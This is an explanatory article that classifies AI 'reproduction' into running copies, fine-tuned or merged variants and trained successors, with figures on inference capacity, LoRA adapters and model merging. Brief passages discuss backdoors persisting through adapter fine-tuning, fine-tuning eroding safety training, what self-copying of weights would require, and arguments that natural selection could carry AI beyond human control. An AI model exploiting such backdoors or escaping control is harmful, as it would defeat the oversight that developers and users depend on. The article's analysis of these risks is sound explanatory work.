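# Running copies, fine-tuned variants and newly trained successors: three forms of AI reproduction

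## What does it mean for an AI model to reproduce?

In writing about artificial intelligence, "reproduction" means the ways an existing AI model gives rise to more models, or to more working copies of itself. It takes three forms: people run more copies of the model, make variants of it by changing its contents or mixing them with another model's, and train new models to succeed it. The word comes from biology, and writers use it mainly because some researchers expect AI models to evolve by natural selection, as living things do, and fear that this could take them out of human control. How plausible that is depends a good deal on which kind of reproduction they have in mind.

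### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made up of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, usually called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights are numbers stored in a file, and together they determine how the network turns an input into an output. Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

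A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Because the draw is partly random, the same weights can give different answers to the same question.

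Training sets the weights. Developers start with random numbers, have the network predict the next token in a piece of text, compare the prediction with the actual next token, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to its use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

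This work is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) puts the pre-training of one of the smallest current models on the order of 10²³ FLOP.

### Three forms and a test for each

The origin of the weights is enough to tell the forms of reproduction apart.

A running copy of a model uses the same weights as the original. The term can mean either one set of those weights loaded onto a group of chips or one of the many conversations and tasks that such a set usually serves at once.

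A variant is a model made by altering or combining existing weights. Fine-tuning alters them. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. The result still counts as a variant because the full set of weights in use is new. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with little or no training.

A successor is a model that developers train from scratch and that either takes over from an earlier model or learns from it. Without such a tie to an earlier model, training a new one is not reproduction.

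Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can produce either a variant or a successor. Hintze had a small language model teach a "child" whose network began with random weights, so the child is a successor. If developers instead fine-tune an existing model on the teacher's outputs, they get a variant of the existing model, however much it learns from the teacher.

| Form | Test | What carries over | Where variation comes from |
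|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Weights unchanged | All the weights, exactly | Nothing in the weights; only prompts, memory, tools and random draws differ |
| Variant | Existing weights altered or combined | The existing weights, as a starting point or as ingredients | New training data and scoring, added weights, the choice of models to merge |
| Successor | Weights trained anew | No weights; often the design, data and training methods, sometimes the earlier model's outputs | Random starting weights, and changes in design, data and methods |

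### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection makes a trait more common over generations when the trait helps its bearers leave offspring. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the idea to three principles. In his 1978 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others (heredity), and different types leave different numbers of offspring (differences in reproductive success). In one of Darwin's examples, some wolves have longer legs than others, and long-legged wolves tend to have long-legged pups. The long-legged wolves run faster, so they catch more prey and raise more young, and long legs spread.

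Lewontin's conditions are a good guide to where selection can act but weaker proof that it will, and philosophers have found exceptions in both directions. A population changes without meeting them when two types leave equally many offspring but one breeds twice as fast. A population can also meet them without changing, if selection holds it at a stable mixture of types.

Heredity requires generations to be similar, but not to be exact copies, so the theory of natural selection can apply to more than genes. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies it to AI at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he interprets heredity very broadly. On his reading, AI meets the condition if each generation copies earlier ones, learns from them or is influenced by them in any way. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because developers reuse the designs, datasets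 and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks adds that heredity in this sense does not require reproduction. But Mark Ridley's textbook, quoted in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), lists reproduction as the first condition for natural selection, separate from heredity.

Hintze argues that AI models can reproduce even though people and machines do the copying and training, since no known organism reproduces without outside help either. Viruses depend on a host cell for the whole machinery of replication, and humans need a mate as well as amino acids that they must get from food. Hintze's criterion is whether the offspring can reproduce in turn and pass on their differences. This seems right as an account of what the word means. How much of the work people do bears on the separate question of who controls the process.

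Hendrycks' broad reading of heredity is defensible, but it puts very different events under one word. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) similarly groups fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as "reproduction". A claim that holds for one form can then be wrongly applied to another. For example, copying a file of weights takes very few resources, but the same is not true of producing a successor. Hendrycks expects that many AI generations could pass within minutes, because AIs could copy their own code and edit it at will. That may be fair for copies and quick edits in some future system, but it is far from current practice for successors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. An argument that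 combines the speed of copying with the scope for change of newly trained successors therefore doesn't describe either form accurately.

### A new prompt or a new memory

A model's behavior can change a lot while its weights stay the same. A common cause is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input. Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, receives a system prompt along with instructions for calling tools, information about recent files, the user's earlier messages and the current task. Memory often works similarly, with software saving notes from earlier sessions and later adding them to the model's input.

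A model with a new prompt or a new memory is a running copy. The network performs the same calculation as before on different tokens, and if the developer removes the added text, the earlier behavior returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Prompts and stored notes belong to the system, so changing them changes the system but not the model.

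Dalla Riva reaches the same boundary mathematically, treating a trained model with frozen weights as the "organism" and showing that text in the prompt cannot enlarge the set of situations the model can tell apart. An adapter or fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the result no longer applies. The result is less deep than it sounds, because the set already includes every distinction that any possible prompt could bring out, but it illustrates well that a prompt draws on what the weights can already do.

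The objection to this classification is that text and code can also pass from one generation to the next. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system built from AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and set to work toward a goal. The agents modify their own code, test the modified versions and keep the successful changes for later generations. All of this can happen while the model's weights stay the same. In that case the agent evolves, meaning the instructions, notes and code around the model, and the system is most clearly described as a lineage of agents that each use a running copy of the same model. Calling every new prompt a variant would blur the distinction between the agent and the model, and would also make each conversation with its own history a new kind of model.

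### Long further training

Further training raises the opposite difficulty. The weights come from an earlier model, but training may have changed them so much that the earlier model looks like little more than raw material.

Cursor built Composer 2, for example, from Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open for anyone to download and change. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to update all of the weights. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cites Lee Robinson of Cursor as saying that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from the base. For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85 percent of the computing power went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

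Composer 2.5 is mostly Cursor's work if measured by effort, but it is still a variant of Kimi K2.5 because its training started from Kimi's weights. A rule based on the amount of training would need a threshold, and there is no obvious place to put one, because nothing in particular happens to a model when the later training passes half of the total. Outsiders could seldom apply such a rule anyway, since the figures come from the developer. By contrast, whether training started from another model's weights is a yes-or-no fact, though developers don't always publicize it, as the word "quietly" in The Decoder's headline suggests.

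Developers already distinguish between training a model from scratch and continuing to train an existing one. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), on a method for handling long texts, describes an experiment of each kind. In one, the developers trained a model "from scratch" on 400 billion tokens. In the other, they trained an existing model, Qwen3-4B, on a further 85 billion tokens, which they call continual pre-training. Cursor likewise contrasts Composer 2.5 with a larger model that it was training from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

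The same rule applies to models that combine inherited and newly initialized weights. Cursor added layers to Composer 2 to make it generate text faster, and trained them from random weights. Most of the network still descends from Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 as a whole is still a variant.

Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, of Kimi K2.5. Under this rule, both are therefore variants of Kimi and neither is a successor, although in ordinary speech Composer 2.5 is the successor of Composer 2. A model can also reproduce without a change in product name. Cursor uses its customers' interactions with Composer as training signals and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. Dalla Riva treats the training of a single model as development, comparable to the growth of an organism, and counts only finished models as members of the population.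 On that view, the intermediate states of a training run are not offspring while they stay in the laboratory, but a checkpoint that Cursor ships to its users is offspring and counts as a new variant.

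## What happens when more copies of a model are run?

To run a model, an operator copies its weights to a server and loads them into the memory of the chips that will do the calculations. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so software spreads the weights over several. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives figures for running Kimi K2.6, which appears to have the same design as Kimi K2.5, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the model's trillion weights take up about 500 of the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory.

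The chips then handle each request in two stages. During prefill, they process all the prompt's tokens at once and save intermediate results in a store called the KV cache. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes.

Because inference leaves the weights unchanged, one loaded set can serve many users at once. Software groups their requests into a batch, and the chips read the weights from memory once to compute the next token for every request in the batch. Each request has its own cache, which keeps one user's text from affecting another user's answer.

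A count of running copies can therefore refer to loaded sets or to streams, which are individual conversations and agent tasks. To add a loaded set, an operator needs free chips and has to load the whole file again. Adding a stream requires only a place in a batch and some memory for the cache. The number of loaded sets shows how much hardware a model occupies, but the number of streams is a better guide to how much it can do.

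A single stream can pass through two loaded sets of weights. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes servers that run prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, so that a burst of new prompts doesn't hold up answers already in progress. Both pools need the weights, and operators can enlarge each one independently.

### What limits the number of streams

Memory capacity is one limit on how many streams a rack can run at once. After loading Kimi K2.6, the rack in Epoch AI's example has room for the caches of about 46,000 streams with 8,000 tokens each. At 128,000 tokens, which is common in long programming sessions, each cache is 16 times as large and the rack has room for fewer than 3,000.

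In practice, other limits usually apply first. One is memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data out of memory. The rack moves 576 terabytes per second, so it takes almost 0.9 milliseconds to read all the weights, which it must do at every decoding step whether the batch contains 100 streams or 800. Reading one stream's cache adds only about half a microsecond, so a larger batch spreads most of the reading time over more users.

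The other limit is arithmetic. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. For Kimi's 32 billion active weights, this is about 64 billion FLOP, plus the work of relating the token to the earlier text. Batching doesn't reduce this work, so twice as many streams need twice as much arithmetic.

For a batch of *B* streams, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI estimates the total time in milliseconds as the larger of two quantities:

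- 869 + 0.5*B*, the time for moving data
- 1.5*B*, the time for arithmetic

The arithmetic and the data traffic take equal time at about 870 streams. Below that number, adding streams increases the rack's total output. Above it, the chips are already calculating as fast as they can, so each extra stream slows down the others. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to about 130 streams, because the arithmetic grows faster with input length than the data traffic does.

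These are theoretical values. After calibrating the calculation against 111 test runs on real hardware, Epoch AI estimated the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens per second for the shorter requests. That is enough for 4,000 streams at 100 tokens per second, or more than 11,000 at 35, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will accept. A count of streams is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their speed and the length of the text.

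### How many "digital workers" could OpenAI run?

In the best-known recent estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used computing power to calculate how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do. Their median was 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI produces in a day. From press reports, it inferred that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used 44 percent of it, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, for inference. Chips spend much of their time below full speed, so this comes to around 10²⁵ FLOP per day. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 100 to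 600 billion FLOP in total, so the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day.

A second approach started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an average of 4,000 tokens per message, that came to about 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter as many for software developers who use the model directly brought the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day.

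Converting tokens into workers was harder, and Epoch AI's two methods give very different answers. One assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or around 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of 80 million people. The other uses software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI models. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full working day. By this method, the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

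The methods differ in how much human work they assume a token represents. The first treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person's thinking would produce in the same working time. The ratio also depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need by this measure, so Epoch AI had good reason not to rely on the software tasks alone. Still, the median of 7 million is a compromise between two ways of converting tokens into human work, and better data on OpenAI's chips would not settle which is right.

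An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP per day is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although 7 million is only about 70 times as large. This method is the weakest of the three because nobody knows the brain's figure with much confidence, and a model doesn't need to match a brain's arithmetic to do the same task.

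The number of streams is easier to calculate. Nineteen trillion tokens per day is about 220 million per second, enough for 2.2 million streams at 100 tokens per second. There are fewer streams than workers in the median estimate because a stream can run day and night. Each stream produces 8.6 million tokens per day, equal to the output of 36 workers by the thinking-speed method or between 1 and 11 by the task method.

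The number of loaded sets is much smaller again. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model the size of Kimi K2.6 needs at least seven. A fleet of 480,000 H100s could hold at most about 70,000 sets, with little memory left for caches.

| Unit | Number on the same hardware | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded sets of weights | At most about 70,000 | The model takes up 500 gigabytes |
| Streams | 2.2 million | Each runs at 100 tokens per second, day and night |
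| Workers, by thinking speed | 80 million | A GPT-5 token equals a token of human thought |
| Workers, by task | 2.4 to 24 million | METR's software tasks are typical of work |
| Workers, by brain computing power | About 100,000 | A brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |

Token totals mainly measure computing effort, not practical value, as The Decoder pointed out when Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens per month. This weakens all the token-based figures, because a model that reasons longer produces more tokens and so is counted as more workers, even if its answers are no better.

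### Counts from 2026

Newer estimates cover more hardware, but they don't all count the same thing. A blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimated 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. This is close to Epoch AI's 7 million for OpenAI alone, but only by coincidence. The post defines a worker as a stream that produces 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week, or 57.6 million tokens per month. Together, these workers would produce about 13 trillion tokens per day, less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. That seems too low, since Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 12 to 16 million H100s, at least 25 times OpenAI's inference fleet.

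Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives a much wider range. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up around 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, these chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. If each stream runs at 100 tokens per second, that is 200 million streams with the shorter inputs and 5 million with the longer ones. The fortyfold difference comes entirely from input length, and agents tend to work with long inputs.

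In the most recent count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. They define an agent as one continuously running session, so each agent is a stream. These chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, providing as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. On a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 1.9 billion.

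These are estimates of capacity, and much of it may go unused. Li and Bye warn that demand might not keep up and that delays in building data centers could limit the available hardware. The calculation also assigns all the chips to inference, although developers need many for training.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The comparison uses a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* because FLOP per second alone is a poor guide to inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had already used memory bandwidth to count research agents.

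### Copies that software starts

Software starts most of these copies. Many operators use automatic scaling, in which a program monitors the number of waiting requests and loads the weights onto more chips when the queue grows. When traffic falls, the program shuts down some copies and frees their chips for other work. The operator sets the rule and usually a maximum number of copies, but no one approves each new copy.

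Agents also start other agents. *About InferenceX*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a test based on recorded programming sessions in which a main conversation can launch several child conversations, wait for their results and then continue. This is now an ordinary way to use a model. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long agent sessions have come to dominate traffic on commercial servers since November 2025.

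When an agent launches another agent, it sends a new request, often to the same servers, without copying any weights. The new agent is one more stream. The parent can run on a different machine from the model. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant described in Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026), typically runs on a user's own computer and calls on larger models such as ChatGPT or Claude to do its work. Deleting OpenClaw from the computer wouldn't affect the larger model's weights.

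If agents launch enough child agents, the queue grows and automatic scaling loads more sets of weights. The agents have then increased both the number of agents and the number of loaded copies of the model, without having access to the weight file. To copy its own weights to another machine and run them there, a model would need both the file and chips to run it on.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

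The largest well-documented case of many copies working together is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and was one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the group that solved it had around 10,000 agents running at once. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* cites company representatives as saying that a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million.

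The agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. OpenAI's account shows that many joined later, although Live Science wrote that the agents worked for 88 hours straight. OpenAI started with several famous problems at once. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the company moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

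Over 88 hours, 130 billion tokens is an average of 410,000 per second, or 41 for each of 10,000 agents. By Epoch AI's figures, one rack running Kimi K2.6 can produce about 410,000 tokens per second with short inputs, but with 128,000-token inputs it would take around 40 racks. OpenAI hasn't said how large its model is, and a model larger than Kimi K2.6 would need more racks. Even so, the 10,000 agents almost certainly shared far fewer than 10,000 loaded sets of weights.

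It is less clear how much the number of agents contributed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of parallel agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. OpenAI's run is evidence that such a group can solve a very hard problem, but the company also used a new model, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time. OpenAI has not reported how well 100 agents using the same model would have done on Navier–Stokes.

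### How identical copies come to differ

Ten thousand streams with the same weights would be of little use if they all did the same thing. Some variety comes from sampling each token at random, but most comes from the tasks, instructions, tools and notes that people and software give each stream. For example, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try a range of approaches.

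As a stream continues, its own output adds to these differences. An agent that has spent a day on one approach to a problem has a long record of attempts and results in its context, the text the model uses to produce the next token. The chips store a processed form of this record in the stream's cache. When the session ends, the server can delete the cache, and a new stream then starts without anything the agent worked out.

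Saving the text is enough to preserve the differences. Any server with the same weights loaded can process the saved text, rebuild the cache and continue the work. Software can also pass text from one stream to another. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and give them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

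However, text can convey only a small part of what many copies learn. Some current models accept up to a million tokens of context, but the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem produced 130,000 times as much. Someone or something has to choose what to keep, and the rest doesn't reach the other copies.

Developers can also train the model on the records, which moves what the streams learned out of the text and into the weights, as Cursor does with its customers' sessions. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems, had put drafts into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before it was published. It says data from such use is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. During the run, the company switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model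 when one became available, so from then on each agent was a running copy of a variant.

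## How are variants made by fine-tuning and merging?

Making a variant usually takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch, because the variant starts from existing weights. Developers can fine-tune all the weights, train an adapter or merge finished models.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, as pre-training does, but starts from a copy of the parent's weights and uses new examples. Before each step, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The child's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the parent's weights and ΔΦ is the sum of all the steps. ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀.

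A fine-tuned variant keeps its parent's design, but any of the weights may change. Fine-tuning can use a modest amount of new data. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used open safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, were fine-tuned on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples.

Hardware is the greater obstacle, because the software has to store a gradient and some running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that works on fine-tuning, estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

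### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the most common kind of adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning changes each matrix in a fairly simple way, so that the product of two much thinner matrices could express the change:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

Here *W*₀ is the parent's matrix, with *d* rows and *k* columns. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts out filled with zeros, so *BA* is zero and the variant behaves exactly like its parent until training begins.

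GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights, has square matrices with 12,288 rows and columns. For one of them, the count is as follows:

- Full fine-tuning trains 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights.
- An adapter of rank 4 trains 12,288 × 4 weights in *B* and 4 × 12,288 in *A*, or 98,304 in total.

The adapter therefore trains one weight for every 1,536 in the original matrix. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*₀ and can change every entry, but the changes can combine only four independent patterns.

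Hu and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on two matrices in each layer of a 350-gigabyte model and stored them in a 35-megabyte file. Storing the model with a hundred such adapters takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned models. Training needed 350 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.2 terabytes, because the software keeps no gradients or running averages for the fixed weights. Thinking Machines calculates that this kind of training still takes slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

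An operator can add *BA* to *W*₀ once and run the result like any other model, or keep the adapter separate. If the adapter is separate, a server can hold many adapters alongside one set of the parent's weights and answer requests for all of them in the same batch. One loaded set of weights then serves streams from many variants, so counting loaded sets no longer shows how many models are running.

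### How adapters compare with full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning, but later experiments often found them somewhat worse. To see when each result holds, Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, searching each time for the best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. On small and medium datasets, adapters with enough capacity learned as well as full fine-tuning. They fell behind when the dataset held more information than they could store. They also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. Hu and colleagues had adapted these matrices.

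In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training supplies. The usual methods give the model one score per attempt, which conveys about one bit. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights to store them in. The argument doesn't extend to methods that extract more than a single score from each attempt.

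Work from 2026 suggests that some of the reported gaps come from poor tuning. Alderete and colleagues trained two language models, each with 400 million weights, to recognize unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. They then used the same search to choose both learning rates for one of the models, and the gap closed. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared the original adapter method with nine proposed improvements, and all ten were within 1 to 2 percent of each other after tuning.

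Adding a lot of new knowledge with adapters is harder. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that high-rank adapters matched full training at updating the knowledge of a model with a billion weights, while the smallest adapters fell slightly short. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) describes adapters as often worse on mixed data and on series of tasks, partly because they don't use all the capacity their rank provides. Much of this evidence comes from small models, and it supports using adapters to change style, format or a particular skill more strongly than using them to add a lot of knowledge.

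### What a variant can lose

Fine-tuning optimizes a model only for the new data, so older abilities can fade. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained small language models on a series of tasks and measured how much their performance dropped on the earlier ones. Adapters reduced the average drop from 19.9 percent to 0.6 percent, probably because the parent's weights stayed fixed.

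*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found instead that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task but more after several, because each round of training added strong patterns to the weights that were unlike any in the parent, and these accumulated. Which result applies probably depends on the model and how the rounds follow one another, so adapters don't reliably prevent forgetting. But the forgetting is reversible if the adapter is kept separate, because removing it restores the parent exactly. After full fine-tuning, restoring the parent requires a saved copy of it.

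Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken this safety training in a variant. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites a series of studies in which this happened even though the new examples were harmless. One proposed explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, which later training easily disturbs.

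A variant can also inherit its parent's faults, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden association that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data erases backdoors more effectively than adapters, which often leave them working. A developer who chooses an adapter to preserve the parent's abilities may therefore preserve its faults too.

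### Merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models with the same design, the merged model has the weights

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often gives a better model than picking the best of them. The merged model is also no larger than either parent and costs no more to run.

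Averaging weights usually works only for models with a common ancestor. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore learn similar features in different positions. Averaging them mixes unrelated features and usually ruins the model, as Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Variants of the same parent keep its arrangement, so their weights correspond.

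They also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound for the equal average of two trained models with a shared starting point. Its error exceeds the mean of their two errors by at most

(*L*/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where *L* limits how sharply the error can curve as the weights change, and the second factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. Researchers have developed ways to line up the units of unrelated networks before averaging them, but Song and Zheng still regard a shared starting point as the most important condition.

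A second method works with the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights instead of with whole models. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a parent's weights from those of its fine-tuned child and called the difference a task vector. Adding the vector to the parent recreates the child, while subtracting it moves the parent's weights in the opposite direction. To make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic, they fine-tuned it on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little loss of fluency.

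Task vectors can also combine skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks and added the vectors in pairs. The merged models kept 98.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy on average. Accuracy fell as more vectors were added, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2 percent. One cause of such losses is interference, which occurs when fine-tuning has increased a weight in one model and decreased it in another. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy called TIES-Merging. This method discards the smallest changes, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction.

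Merging requires the model files and enough memory to process them, but no training data or gradients, so people can combine models made by strangers. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on the sharing site Hugging Face and used their task vectors to improve four text classifiers of their own. None of the 427 had been made for this purpose, and the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

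People used to choose which models to merge, and in what proportions, by trial and error. Akiba and colleagues, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, automated this with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm generates many sets of mixing proportions, with separate values for each layer. Software builds the merged models and scores them on chosen tasks, and the algorithm uses the best scorers to generate the next sets. Another version leaves the layers unchanged and searches for a good order in which to run layers from different models, so the models don't need a common ancestor.

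The search combined a Japanese language model with models specialized in mathematics to produce a Japanese model that could solve mathematical problems. The new model had 7 billion weights and outperformed some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion. The search involved no gradient training, although the parent models had already been trained extensively that way. People chose the parents and set the goal by choosing the tests, so the search automated only how the models were combined.

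### The family trees of two million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected information on all 1.86 million models that Hugging Face listed. A model's metadata can include its license, languages, task and parent (the model it was made from), and they used the parent labels to link models into family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations, and some lineages on the site are almost 40 generations deep.

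The trees include fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. For their main comparison of relatives, Laufer and colleagues used only fine-tuned models. They left out merges, which are much rarer and can have several parents. They liken merging to sexual reproduction.

They counted a mutation when a trait in the metadata differed between parent and child. Where a model can have several values, as with languages, the mutation rate is

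1 − (number of shared values) / (number of values that appear in either model)

If the parent lists languages A, B and C and the child lists B, C and D, they share two of the four languages, so the rate is one half. For a trait with only one value, the rate is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. Licenses changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and tasks in 23 percent.

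Most changes ran in one direction. Among the 20 most common licenses, Laufer and colleagues found 140 pairs in which changes from one license to the other outnumbered changes back. A single ordering of the licenses matched the direction of 132 of these pairs, or 94 percent, and 84 percent of all individual changes. They chose the ordering to fit the data, so it would match more than half of the pairs even if the directions were random, but 94 percent is too high to be explained this way. An ordering of tasks matched 95 percent of the task changes.

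Child models tended to have less restrictive licenses than their parents, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. They also listed fewer languages, usually moving toward English alone. On average, the parent's description was about twice as long as the child's.

Siblings' full sets of labels also had more in common with each other than with their parent's. Independent, random changes would have the opposite effect, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. The children must therefore have changed in similar ways.

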